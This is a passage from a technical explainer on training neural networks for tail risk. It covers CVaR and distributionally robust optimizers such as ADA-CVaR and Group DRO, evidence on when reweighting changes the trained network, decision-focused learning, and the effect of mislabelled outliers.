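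For convex losses, the multilevel method gets within ε of the lowest CVaR with a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/(αε²), apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of the size of the dataset. Levy and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from randomly drawn examples can do better in the worst case. The corresponding guarantee for the truncated loss is 1/(α²ε²), which is a hundred times as large at α = 0.01.

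In practice, the plain batch method worked better. Levy and colleagues tested both methods on two image tasks. One mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones, and the other was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained only linear classifiers, using features from pretrained networks. They minimized CVaR and the two forms of the chi-square loss.

Batches of between 50 and 5,000 examples came within 2% of the best training objective with 27 to 36 times less computation on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times less on the digits, than processing the full dataset at every step. The multilevel method converged much more slowly because its occasional large corrections increase the variance. The bias was usually negligible for batches larger than 10, far below the worst-case bound. Levy and colleagues found that the batch CVaR was indeed too low, but the classifier that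 minimized it was close to the one that minimized the true CVaR.

They report running times for the chi-square loss with a penalty. On ImageNet, coming within 2% of the best value took 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000, 380 minutes with the full dataset, and 850 minutes with batches of 10. The batches of 10 were slow mostly because of the overhead of so many small steps, and on the digits they never came within 2%.

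In the digit task, training on these losses also lowered the loss on the worst group by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, with negligible harm to the average. On ImageNet, it lowered the loss on the ten worst classes by 5% to 10% and raised their accuracy by about four percentage points, but the average loss rose by up to 10% and average accuracy fell by about one point. Since the classifiers were linear, these experiments don't show whether the bias stays harmless when all the layers of a deep network are trained.

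### Focused Online Learning

Another approach is to draw difficult examples more often and take an ordinary gradient step on each example drawn, without the factor 1/α. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler introduced such a method, Focused Online Learning, for the maximum loss. Their paper also proves that a few rare examples can be enough to learn a rare scenario.

The method is a game between a learner, which is the network, and a sampler. SGD updates the network to lower the loss, while the sampler keeps a value for each example and adjusts these values to draw examples with high losses. As in a bandit problem, the sampler gets losses only for the examples it draws. It therefore has to return to seemingly easy examples from time to time, in case the network has become worse on them.

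The values sit at the ends of the branches of a binary tree, one for each example, and all start at 1. Every other node stores the sum of the two nodes below it. Each step then runs as follows:

1. With probability 1/2, draw an example uniformly. Otherwise start at the top of the tree and go left or right with probabilities proportional to the two sums, until reaching an example.
2. Give the network an ordinary SGD step on this example.
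3. Multiply the example's value by e^(ηℓ/p), where ℓ is its loss, p is the probability with which the sampler drew it, and η sets the speed of adjustment.
4. Update the sums on the path back to the top.

Dividing by p compensates for the sampler drawing some examples rarely. An example with a high loss quickly gains value, while one with a loss of zero keeps its old value as the others grow. Each draw or update takes little compute because, with 246,000 examples, it passes through only 18 levels of the tree.

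If the learner makes a limited number of errors in total, whatever examples the sampler chooses, the method guarantees that a majority vote of classifiers saved at random steps is correct on every training example. The Perceptron, an early linear classifier, meets this condition when a flat boundary separates the data with a margin. Neural networks have no such general guarantee, so the evidence that the method works for them is experimental.

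Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested the method on face detection. They downloaded 30,000 photographs tagged "face", and an existing face detector found 32,000 faces in them. They added 250,000 crops without faces and scaled all the images to 28 by 28 pixels. They first trained a network with plain SGD and discarded every image it misclassified, so that some setting of the network's weights could classify all the remaining images correctly. They then used 90% of these images for training and the rest for testing. Both methods started from the same random weights and used batches of 64.

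| | Focused Online Learning | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the training set | about 30 | 14,000 |
| Training error | 0% | 0.13% |
| Test error | 0.14% | 0.35% |

The results differed because plain SGD spent most of its time on images the network already classified correctly. At an error rate of 0.13%, the network misclassifies only one image in 769, so a uniform batch of 64 contains a misclassified image about once in 12 steps. The focused sampler could fill about half of each batch with misclassified images.

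The filtering removed about 4,000 of the 32,000 faces and a similar number of the other crops. Some of these images probably had wrong labels, since the labels came from an automatic detector, but others may have been the rare, difficult faces that a tail loss should help with. The filtering came before the split, so the test set also excludes every image that the first network got wrong. The experiment shows that focused sampling reaches zero error much faster when zero error is possible, but it doesn't test what happens when the network can't fit some of the examples.

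The same paper compared Focused Online Learning with AdaBoost, using SGD to train each AdaBoost classifier. AdaBoost reached zero training error after 20 passes and Focused Online Learning after 27. But AdaBoost's result was a vote of ten networks, which takes ten times as long to run as a single network.

### ADA-CVaR

ADA-CVaR, a method by Curi and colleagues, extends this game from the single worst example to the worst αn examples. The sampler now searches for the set of αn examples with the highest total loss. ADA-CVaR keeps one value per example, since even 1,000 examples contain about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, far too many to keep a value for each. It makes the probability of a set proportional to the product of its members' values. This distribution over sets is a simple case of a determinantal point process.

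The sampler draws an example with a probability equal to its chance of being in the set, divided by αn. That chance is at most 1, so the sampling probability is at most 1/(αn), the cap that defines CVaR. Suppose the set size is two and there are five examples, one with a value of 96 and four with a value of 1. If the probabilities were proportional to the values, the sampler would draw the first example 96% of the time. ADA-CVaR draws it 49% of the time and each of the others 13%.

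The network then takes an ordinary gradient step on the chosen example, and the sampler raises that example's value according to its loss, as in Focused Online Learning. All values start equal, so training begins with the average loss and gradually moves towards CVaR. The method is plain SGD if the set contains the whole dataset, and essentially Focused Online Learning if it contains one example. For large datasets, Curi and colleagues approximate the probabilities and use the same kind of tree.

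Under their guarantee, the gap to the lowest CVaR shrinks as √(n log n / T) after T draws, so training may need several passes over the data before the guarantee is useful. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can nearly minimize any weighted average of the losses, which is computationally intractable in general for neural networks. As with Focused Online Learning, the case for using the method with deep networks depends on experiments.

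Curi and colleagues compared ADA-CVaR with the average loss, the truncated loss and a smoothed truncated loss. ADA-CVaR reached 85% training accuracy after 7 passes over the data, the average loss after 9 and the smoothed loss after 21. The truncated loss never got above 70%. A pass took about the same time with each method. At the learning rates that worked for ADA-CVaR, the truncated and smoothed losses usually produced numbers too large for the computer to represent, so they needed much lower rates.

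They first tested linear models on six regression datasets and eight classification datasets, at α = 0.01 and with batches of 64 or 128, so a batch contained about one tail example on average. The truncated loss still did well in regression. On a dataset of computer activity, it gave a CVaR of 2.12, compared with 2.32 for ADA-CVaR, 2.85 for the smoothed loss and 9.95 for the average loss. But the average loss on new data rose from 0.30 under ERM to 0.58 under ADA-CVaR.

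They then trained deep networks on three image datasets. On the two simpler ones, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all four methods reached 99% test accuracy. ADA-CVaR had the lowest CVaR on both, but training on the average loss came close, with 0.33 against 0.31 on MNIST and 0.38 against 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. The methods differed more on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Curi and colleagues also tested how the methods handle class proportions that differ between training and testing. For the eight classification datasets, they removed examples of the more common class until it made up 10% of the training data, and left the test data unchanged. At α = 0.1, ADA-CVaR had the highest test accuracy on most of the datasets. On a gene-sequence dataset, it reached 84%, compared with 77% for the truncated loss, 73% for the smoothed loss and 50% for the average loss. Repeating examples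 of the rare class until the classes were balanced raised accuracy to 61% for the average loss and 89% for ADA-CVaR.

Such rebalancing can also do harm if the test data are unbalanced. On a census dataset where one class was ten times as common as the other in training and a hundred times as common in the test, rebalancing reduced ADA-CVaR's accuracy from 94% to 40%. On CIFAR-10 with uneven class sizes in training, ADA-CVaR was more accurate than the alternatives at every degree of unevenness. Its lead over training on the average loss was large for the VGG-16 network but small for ResNet-18, possibly because ResNet-18 fitted every training image under either loss.

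### Lowering CVaR with near-uniform predictions

A classifier can have a low CVaR and still be nearly useless. If it gives each of K classes the same probability, its loss is log K on every example, so its CVaR is also log K at every α. This is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. An accurate classifier can have a higher CVaR if it is very confident in the few cases it gets wrong.

The table gives test results from Curi and colleagues for the two-class census dataset and for CIFAR-10. The last row is a calculation for equal probabilities.

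| Training method | Census accuracy | Census CVaR | Census average loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 CVaR | CIFAR-10 average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85% | 3.13 | 0.32 | 94% | 2.49 | 0.24 |
| Truncated loss | 71% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 59% | 2.02 | 1.32 |
| Smoothed truncated loss | 85% | 3.08 | 0.32 | 86% | 2.79 | 0.32 |
| ADA-CVaR | 85% | 1.95 | 0.37 | 94% | 2.36 | 0.25 |
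| Equal probabilities | – | 0.69 | 0.69 | – | 2.30 | 2.30 |

On the census data, the truncated loss gave almost exactly the values that a network would get by assigning every class equal probability. On CIFAR-10 it gave the lowest CVaR of the four methods, but the network misclassified 41% of the images. ADA-CVaR's CVaR of 2.36 was slightly worse than the 2.30 that a network would get by assigning the ten classes equal probability for every image.

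Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, prove that this pull is a property of CVaR itself. Suppose 80% of the cases with a certain input belong to class A and 20% to class B, and the threshold is 0.5. The average loss is lowest when the classifier predicts these probabilities, but the truncated loss is lowest when it predicts 61% for A and 39% for B.

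At 61%, the loss on a case of class A equals the threshold of 0.5. More confidence in A would raise the loss on B, while the loss on A would fall below the threshold, where it doesn't count. Moving from the true probabilities to 61% and 39% reduces the average excess over the threshold from 0.22 to 0.09. The distortion comes from uncertainty about the class, so a better optimizer would not remove it. If the inputs determine the classes and the network can fit every example with confidence, its CVaR approaches zero, and predicting equal probabilities no longer helps.

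On the census data, the truncated loss minimized CVaR further than ADA-CVaR did, which is partly why ADA-CVaR produced the more useful classifier. Curi and colleagues also chose the classification settings, such as the learning rate, by accuracy on validation data, which favours runs whose predicted probabilities are not close to equal. A developer who trains a classifier on CVaR therefore also needs to monitor its accuracy and average loss.

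### Optimizers in recent work

Work from 2026 still uses these approaches. In October, Löhr and colleagues used ADA-CVaR and SQwash, a gradient-based method from 2022, as their two baselines for CVaR training.

Their own method avoids tail gradients by training a network in the usual way. For each new input, it estimates a range of plausible class probabilities from similar training examples. It then chooses the prediction with the lowest truncated loss under the worst probabilities in that range, using a threshold set on held-out data. On medical images with increasing levels of corruption, its CVaR was as low as or lower than that of both alternatives at α = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. Its average loss was slightly higher at low levels of corruption and lower at high levels.

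*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, from November 2026, uses the batch approach, computing the weights of its entropy-smoothed CVaR within each mini-batch. The smoothing lets every example contribute to the gradient. But when a batch has no examples from the true tail, its own worst examples still get the most weight, as with the plain batch CVaR.

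## When tail weighting changes the trained network and when it does not

Minimizing CVaR well can still produce much the same network as ERM. In the CIFAR-10 tests in the previous section, for example, a ResNet-18 trained with ADA-CVaR did only slightly better than one trained on the average loss. Theory predicts little or no difference in two common situations: when only the share of wrong answers matters, and when the network is large enough to fit every training example.

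### Scoring answers as right or wrong

Developers usually train classifiers on a graded loss, such as the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, but judge them by their error rate. The error rate is the average of a second loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. CVaR has a simple formula for this second loss.

Suppose a classifier gets m of n examples wrong. Sorted from worst to best, its losses are m ones followed by n − m zeros, and the tail consists of the first αn of them. If m is at least αn, the tail contains only ones and CVaR is 1. If m is smaller, the tail contains all m ones and otherwise zeros, so its average is m/(αn). With the error rate written as ε = m/n, this gives

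$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

An error rate of 2% therefore means a CVaR of 0.4 at α = 0.05 and of 1 at α = 0.01. The formula depends on the classifier only through ε and never falls as ε rises, so the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR at every α. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. They add that minimizing the error rate and minimizing CVaR have exactly the same solutions if the lowest achievable error rate is below α. Otherwise every classifier has a CVaR of 1, so CVaR cannot be used to rank them.

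Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a similar result for a family of DRO losses. When each example's loss is either zero or one, the adversary can do no better than move weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, so the resulting loss depends on how many examples are misclassified and not on which ones.

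Training uses a graded loss because the right-or-wrong loss has no useful gradient. Hu, Niu and colleagues therefore also studied DRO with graded losses. They prove that, for a classifier that can represent any function and is trained on the true distribution, DRO has a solution that picks the most probable class for each input, just as ERM does. The predicted probabilities may still change. In the example from Löhr and colleagues in the previous section, minimizing the truncated loss lowered the predicted probability of class A from 80% to 61%, which still left A as the chosen class.

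With a limited model and a finite dataset, DRO can move the boundary between the classes. For two classes, Hu, Niu and colleagues show that wherever DRO training converges, ordinary average-loss training could also converge if it used a steeper per-example loss, meaning one that grows faster on badly fitted examples. Training this way may lower the CVaR of the graded loss, but it doesn't ensure fewer errors when the mix of examples changes.

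### Drawing a classifier at random

The formula assumes that the classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues avoid this assumption with a randomized ensemble, which draws one of several models for each prediction. The loss on an example is then the probability of a wrong answer, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose five models are each wrong on 10% of the examples, and no two are wrong on the same example. Then for half of the examples, exactly one model is wrong. If we draw a model at random, the expected loss is 0.2 on these examples and zero on the others. The average loss is still 0.1, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2, compared with 1 for any single model.

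Randomizing a classifier can't raise its CVaR if the average error rate ε stays the same. The losses in the tail, which is the worst-fitted fraction α of the data, can't add up to more than the losses of the whole dataset, so the tail average is at most ε/α. It is also at most 1 because no loss exceeds 1. A deterministic classifier always reaches the smaller of these two bounds.

However, a majority vote of the five models in the example would make no errors, and its CVaR would be zero, because at least four of them are right on every data point. A random draw is more useful on data points that most of the models get wrong, because a vote always fails on them and a draw sometimes doesn't.

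Boosted CVaR Classification, Zhai and colleagues' method, trains the models one after another. Each new model trains on batches that favour examples the earlier ones got wrong. In the main version, each earlier model that got an example wrong multiplies the chance of drawing it by e (about 2.7). A linear program then sets how often to use each model so as to minimise CVaR on validation data. Changing α later requires rerunning only the linear program.

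Zhai and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting reoffending, and on the image datasets CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On all four, the ensemble had a much lower CVaR of the zero-one loss than a single ERM network when α was small. When α was large, their CVaRs were about equal, because the linear program gave almost all the weight to the first model, which was trained with ERM.

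The deterministic baseline is easy to beat at small α, because any deterministic classifier with an error rate above α has a CVaR of 1. The baseline was also a single network rather than a majority vote of the same ensemble, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain requires randomness.

Training 30 models took only three to six times as long as ERM because each model started from a partly trained network. Adding further models improved the results only slowly, although the experiments used 50 or 100. The ensemble also lowered accuracy on examples from the majority group. People can also exploit its random answers. For example, Zhai and colleagues describe someone who resubmits a credit card application until one of the models approves it.

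### Networks that fit every example

If a network's loss is zero on every training example, its average loss, CVaR and maximum loss are all zero, and none of them can fall further. If the losses are tiny, all three are close to zero and can fall only slightly. CVaR is at most the average loss divided by α, so an average training loss of 0.0001 means a CVaR of at most 0.01 at α = 0.01.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied such networks on three tasks where a misleading cue usually predicts the right answer. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. In CelebA, the network must recognize blond hair, which is rare among the men in the dataset. In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.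 Words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions.

After ordinary training with ERM, the networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, including the groups where the cue misleads. On new examples, their overall accuracy was 97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5% on the three tasks, but accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. The rare cases had almost no loss during training, so a tail loss had little left to reduce.

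However, many different networks can fit the same training set and give different answers on new inputs. A tail loss could still be useful if it led training to a better one.

### Why reweighted training can end at the same network

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) examines this possibility for generalized reweighting, which covers any method that gives each example a weight at every step and follows the gradient of the weighted loss. The weights may change with the losses, as in CVaR and other DRO methods, or stay fixed, as in importance weighting, which gives extra weight to examples that are rarer in training than they will be in use.

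The argument is simplest for a linear model that has more parameters than training examples and uses squared loss. The gradient on each example is a multiple of that example's input, and reweighting only rescales it. After any number of steps, the parameters therefore equal their starting values plus some linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example, so every reweighting that brings the training error to zero reaches the same parameters from the same starting values.

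A model with three parameters starts at (0, 0, 0) and trains on two examples, with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and targets 3 and 0. The only combination of the inputs that fits both targets is twice the first minus the second, which gives the parameters (2, −1, 1). The parameters (3, 0, 0) also fit both targets, but training from (0, 0, 0) cannot reach them under any weighting of the two examples.

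A very wide neural network behaves almost like a linear model during training, because each of its weights needs to change only slightly. Zhai and colleagues use this to show that the outputs of a reweighted network and an ERM network become arbitrarily close as the width grows, even on new inputs. Their theorem for squared loss has several conditions:

- The networks are fully connected, very wide and start from the same weights.
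- The learning rate is low, and training continues without early stopping.
- The weight of each example settles at a value above zero.
- The network's gradients on the training examples are linearly independent at the start.

CVaR may not meet the condition on example weights, because examples outside the tail get zero weight and the tail can keep changing. The tilted loss meets it when the network fits the data, because its example weights become equal as the losses approach zero. Linear models don't need the condition if the training error reaches zero. It is less clear how well the theorem describes networks of ordinary width, whose parameters can change enough for the linear approximation to fail.

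Classification needs a different argument because the usual losses only approach zero as the network's parameters grow without limit. For a linear classifier, an example at distance m from the boundary, on the correct side, has a loss of about e^(−sm), where s is the overall size of the parameters. Multiplying this loss by 100 has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by log(100)/s, or about 4.6/s:

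$$100\,e^{-sm}=e^{-s\,(m-4.6/s)} .$$

As s grows, this shift approaches zero, and the boundary approaches that of a hard-margin support vector machine whatever the weights. Zhai and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers and any reweighting whose example weights converge to positive values. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) had already formally analyzed fixed weights, including for nonlinear networks, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

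Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class over the other by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the number of dog labels no longer had any clear relation to the weights.

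Networks trained with different weightings also tended to classify individual images the same way. Byrd and Lipton trained nine networks for each of 17 weightings and took a majority vote for each weighting. On an average test image, 82% of these votes agreed. Among networks that differed only in their random seed, 78% agreed. The effect of weighting also faded when they trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognize paraphrases.

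### Keeping the weights effective

In the classification argument, the weights lose their effect because the parameters keep growing. An L2 penalty limits this growth by adding a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect of weighting. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, did too, though the reason was less clear. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect, and it doesn't penalize large parameters.

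Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about this remedy. A developer who wants one class to count ten times as much gives it a weight of ten, but the effect of that weight depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty. Byrd and Lipton saw no clear way to choose the right strength.

A light penalty is not enough for tail weighting to change the trained network much. Zhai and colleagues show that if a very wide reweighted network is trained with a penalty but still reaches a training loss below δ, its outputs differ from those of an unpenalized ERM network by at most a multiple of √δ. They illustrate this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a penalty of 0.1, ERM, importance weighting and a DRO method all ended at the same parameters. With a penalty of 10, they ended at different parameters, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

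Early stopping works for a similar reason, since it ends training before the network fits every example. A third option is to change the loss used for each example. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* studies losses that fall polynomially, such as 1/z², instead of exponentially as the network classifies an example correctly by a larger margin z.

 

With 1/z², an example with 100 times the weight of another has the same weighted loss when it is ten times as far from the boundary. This ratio of distances stays the same as the parameters grow, so the weights continue to influence the boundary. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) finds that importance weights work better with these losses, even when the model can fit all the data.

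### Min-max training over named groups

Sagawa and colleagues combined regularization with Group DRO, a min-max objective in which the adversary chooses weights for whole groups. Training minimizes the highest average loss of any group. Each group is one combination of correct answer and misleading cue, such as waterbirds on land, and the developer must label every training example with its group. The smallest group had 56 of 4,795 examples in Waterbirds, 1,387 of 162,770 in CelebA and 1,521 of 206,175 in MultiNLI.

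Each group starts with a weight, and training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η sets the speed of adjustment. Then rescale all the group weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the new weight of its group.

The new algorithm gradually increases the weight on groups with high losses. An earlier algorithm switched to whichever group had the highest loss, which was sometimes unstable. Training with the new algorithm took less than 5% longer than with ordinary SGD.

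The formula for right-or-wrong losses also doesn't apply when the groups are named. Suppose that 10 of 100 examples belong to a rare group and a classifier makes five errors. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.5, whichever examples it gets wrong. But the error rate in the rare group can range from zero, if none of the errors are in that group, to 50%, if all five are.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group of new examples, first for ERM and then for Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

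| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard regularization, Group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, as the theory predicts. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds, even though both networks fitted every training example. Sagawa and colleagues still describe the two methods as similar in this setting, but the Waterbirds result suggests that fitting all the data doesn't always remove the effect of the weights.

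The strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, so the networks could no longer fit every training example. With ERM, they fit the rare cases poorly, and worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA. With group DRO, it was 97.5% and 93.4%, and most of this improvement held on new examples.

The lower rows of the table exaggerate the benefit of Group DRO, because strong regularization also made ERM worse. Sagawa and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison, in which they chose the penalty and stopping point separately for each method. They also included a simpler method that draws equally often from every group. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was:

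- 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% with ERM
- 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8% with equal sampling
- 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% with Group DRO

On the two image tasks, equal sampling accounted for most of the improvement. The adversary mattered more on MultiNLI, where equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM. Group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points lower than ERM's.

Some of these Group DRO runs also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, to allow for small groups being harder to learn from. At C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.03 to the loss of a group of 5,600. With a strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

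These tasks have a known misleading cue, which suits Group DRO. Zhai and colleagues cite two 2021 benchmark studies that compared such methods with ERM on more realistic changes in the data. In most cases the methods did not significantly improve on ERM, even with early stopping.

### Regression and decision losses

In regression, the size of an error matters, so the right-or-wrong formula doesn't apply. Hu, Niu and colleagues note that developers usually train and judge a regression model on the same loss, in which case lowering the CVaR of that loss is a real improvement. In the example with targets of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, reducing α moved the prediction from 2 to 5.

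The prediction moved because one number can't fit five different targets. A network large enough to fit every target doesn't face this trade-off, and the theorem on very wide networks concerns squared loss. In regression, tail training should therefore matter most when the model is too simple for the data or when similar inputs lead to different outcomes.

Decisions under uncertainty often have this second property. For example, a model may predict travel times from the weather and the day of the week, and a planner then picks the route with the shortest predicted time. A crossing may be open one day and closed on another with the same inputs, so no model can lead to the best choice every day. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, whose smoothed CVaR appeared earlier, trains such models on the worst regrets, where regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best one in hindsight.

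Minimising the CVaR of regret can lead to a different decision from minimising the CVaR of loss. Suppose route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 5 minutes on the 10% of days when a fast tunnel is open and 40 minutes on the rest. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of travel time is 30 minutes for A and 40 for B, so A is the better choice. The CVaR of regret is 25 minutes for A, because B is 25 minutes faster when the tunnel is open, and 10 minutes for B, so B is the better choice by that measure.

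*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* compares three training losses: the squared error of the predicted costs, SPO+ (a standard substitute for the average regret) and the smoothed CVaR version of SPO+. It tests them on choosing a portfolio, finding a shortest path and filling a knapsack. Each problem has an ordinary version and a long-tailed one, in which some options are good on average but occasionally very bad. In the long-tailed shortest-path problem, for example, the cost of certain roads is multiplied by 0.1 in 80% of cases and by 3 in the other 20%.

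The table shows the CVaR of regret at α = 0.1 on new examples, averaged over five runs.

| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | CVaR version of SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest path, ordinary | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Knapsack, ordinary | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Portfolio, long-tailed | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Shortest path, long-tailed | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
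| Knapsack, long-tailed | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |

On the ordinary problems, the decisions that were best on average also had low tail regret, so CVaR training made no difference. Tuning usually led to a setting that weighted all examples almost equally. On the long-tailed path and knapsack problems, CVaR training cut the tail regret of SPO+ by more than half.

The comparison with squared error is less impressive. On the long-tailed path problem, the difference of 0.29 was smaller than the variation between runs, so a developer could have done about as well by predicting the costs accurately. The advantage on the knapsack problem was clearer, at about 25%. In a test on scheduling tasks around electricity prices, CVaR training lowered the tail regret of SPO+ by about 1% on the original data and 5% on a long-tailed version.

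### A 2026 comparison on network traffic

Classification can also benefit from tail training, though not always in the way one would expect from a tail measure. In *PERO*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model to classify encrypted network traffic, where a missed attack can do serious damage. They compared ERM with CVaR, Group DRO, a log-sum-exp loss called TDRO and their own method, PERO, which uses a small network to predict which examples will have high losses and trains the large model only on those.

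They reported accuracy on all test examples and on the 10% with the highest losses. If all the errors are in this tail, the right-or-wrong formula gives a tail accuracy of 1 − ε/0.1. The table compares this prediction with the results on two of the three datasets.

| Dataset and method | Overall accuracy | Tail accuracy, reported | Tail accuracy, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN services, ERM | 97.68% | 76.83% | 76.8% |
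| VPN services, CVaR | 98.22% | 82.17% | 82.2% |
| VPN services, Group DRO | 96.98% | 69.83% | 69.8% |
| VPN services, TDRO | 96.47% | 64.67% | 64.7% |
| VPN services, PERO | 98.60% | 86.00% | 86.0% |
| USTC-TFC, ERM | 96.99% | 69.93% | 69.9% |
| USTC-TFC, CVaR | 98.08% | 80.84% | 80.8% |
| USTC-TFC, Group DRO | 96.75% | 67.46% | 67.5% |
| USTC-TFC, TDRO | 96.38% | 63.79% | 63.8% |
| USTC-TFC, PERO | 98.23% | 82.29% | 82.3% |

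The tail accuracies therefore add almost no information to the overall ones. The 5-point gain in the tail, from 77% to 82%, is just the 0.5-point overall gain, from 97.7% to 98.2%, divided by 0.1. It does not show that CVaR training sacrificed accuracy on easy cases to improve accuracy on difficult ones.

CVaR training still reduced the number of errors by 23% on the VPN services and by 36% on USTC-TFC. The formula doesn't predict which training loss will find the classifier with the fewest errors. Here, concentrating on badly fitted examples with CVaR produced a better classifier than ERM did. TDRO and Group DRO emphasize those examples in other ways, and both made more errors than ERM on these two datasets.

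Du and colleagues also averaged a score over the traffic classes within the tail, so that rare classes counted as much as common ones. On USTC-TFC, this score was 31% for ERM, 76% for CVaR and 88% for PERO. The formula doesn't determine this result, which suggests that errors were spread more evenly over the classes under CVaR and PERO than under ERM. But each model's worst 10% is a different set of examples, so the scores are not directly comparable.

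CVaR training took more time and memory than ERM because the large model had to evaluate many candidate examples to find the difficult ones. On the VPN services, a CVaR step took 1.57 seconds and used 26 GB of memory, compared with 0.86 seconds and 12 GB for ERM. PERO used about as much time and memory as ERM.

### When to expect a difference

A developer can learn a lot about an ERM network by comparing its results on rare or badly fitted training cases with its results on similar held-out cases. Both are necessary, as two of the CelebA networks show. ERM networks trained with standard regularization and with a strong penalty did about equally badly on the worst group of held-out examples, but only the one with standard regularization had fitted that group in training.

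Group DRO changed nothing in the first setting and more than doubled worst-group accuracy in the second. A tail loss can improve training results on rare cases when those results are poor. If they are already nearly perfect, a developer should expect little from a tail loss alone, and needs to combine it with a strong penalty or early stopping, or collect more examples of the rare cases.

The measure of success also matters. If only the overall error rate counts, the developer can judge a tail loss by validation accuracy, like any other training method that might lower the error rate. If large errors are worse than small ones, or if particular groups matter, the validation measure has to include the size of the errors or the results for each group. For a model that guides decisions, the developer can also check whether the options that look best on average sometimes go badly wrong. If they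 don't, CVaR training will probably lead to the same choices as ordinary training.

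## Outliers and mislabelled data

Tail training helps only if the worst-fitted examples are worth fitting. A high loss can mean that the network hasn't learned a rare case, such as a watermelon in a dataset of faces, or that someone typed a wrong number or chose the wrong class. Both kinds of example end up in the tail because they contradict the pattern in most of the data. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the network fits everything else well, the CVaR at α = 0.01 mostly measures how badly it fits the wrong labels.

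In the earlier fit of one number to the targets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, lowering α moved the prediction towards the 10. A developer who worries about large errors may want this if the 10 is a rare but true value, but not if it is a typing error for 0. The five losses are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them whether the 10 is an error.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that the difficulty of telling real high-loss cases from errors limits every training method. Suppose network A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the examples and zero on the rest, while network B has a loss of 1 on all of them. At α = 0.05, the CVaR is 10 × 0.01/0.05 = 2 for A and 1 for B. If the 1% are real cases, B is better. If they are errors, A is better, because its CVaR on the clean data is zero and B's is still 1. The dataset is the same either way, so any fixed rule for choosing between the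 networks will pick the one with the higher CVaR, by 1, in one of the two situations.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of a fitting method is the share of bad data that can make its result arbitrarily wrong. To find it for the five targets, we can replace the 10 with a larger typing error:

| Training loss (squared error) | Prediction if the error is 10 | Prediction if the error is 1,000 |
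|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 200 |
| CVaR at α = 0.6 | 3.33 | 333 |
| Maximum | 5 | 500 |
| Average after dropping the largest loss | 0 | 0 |

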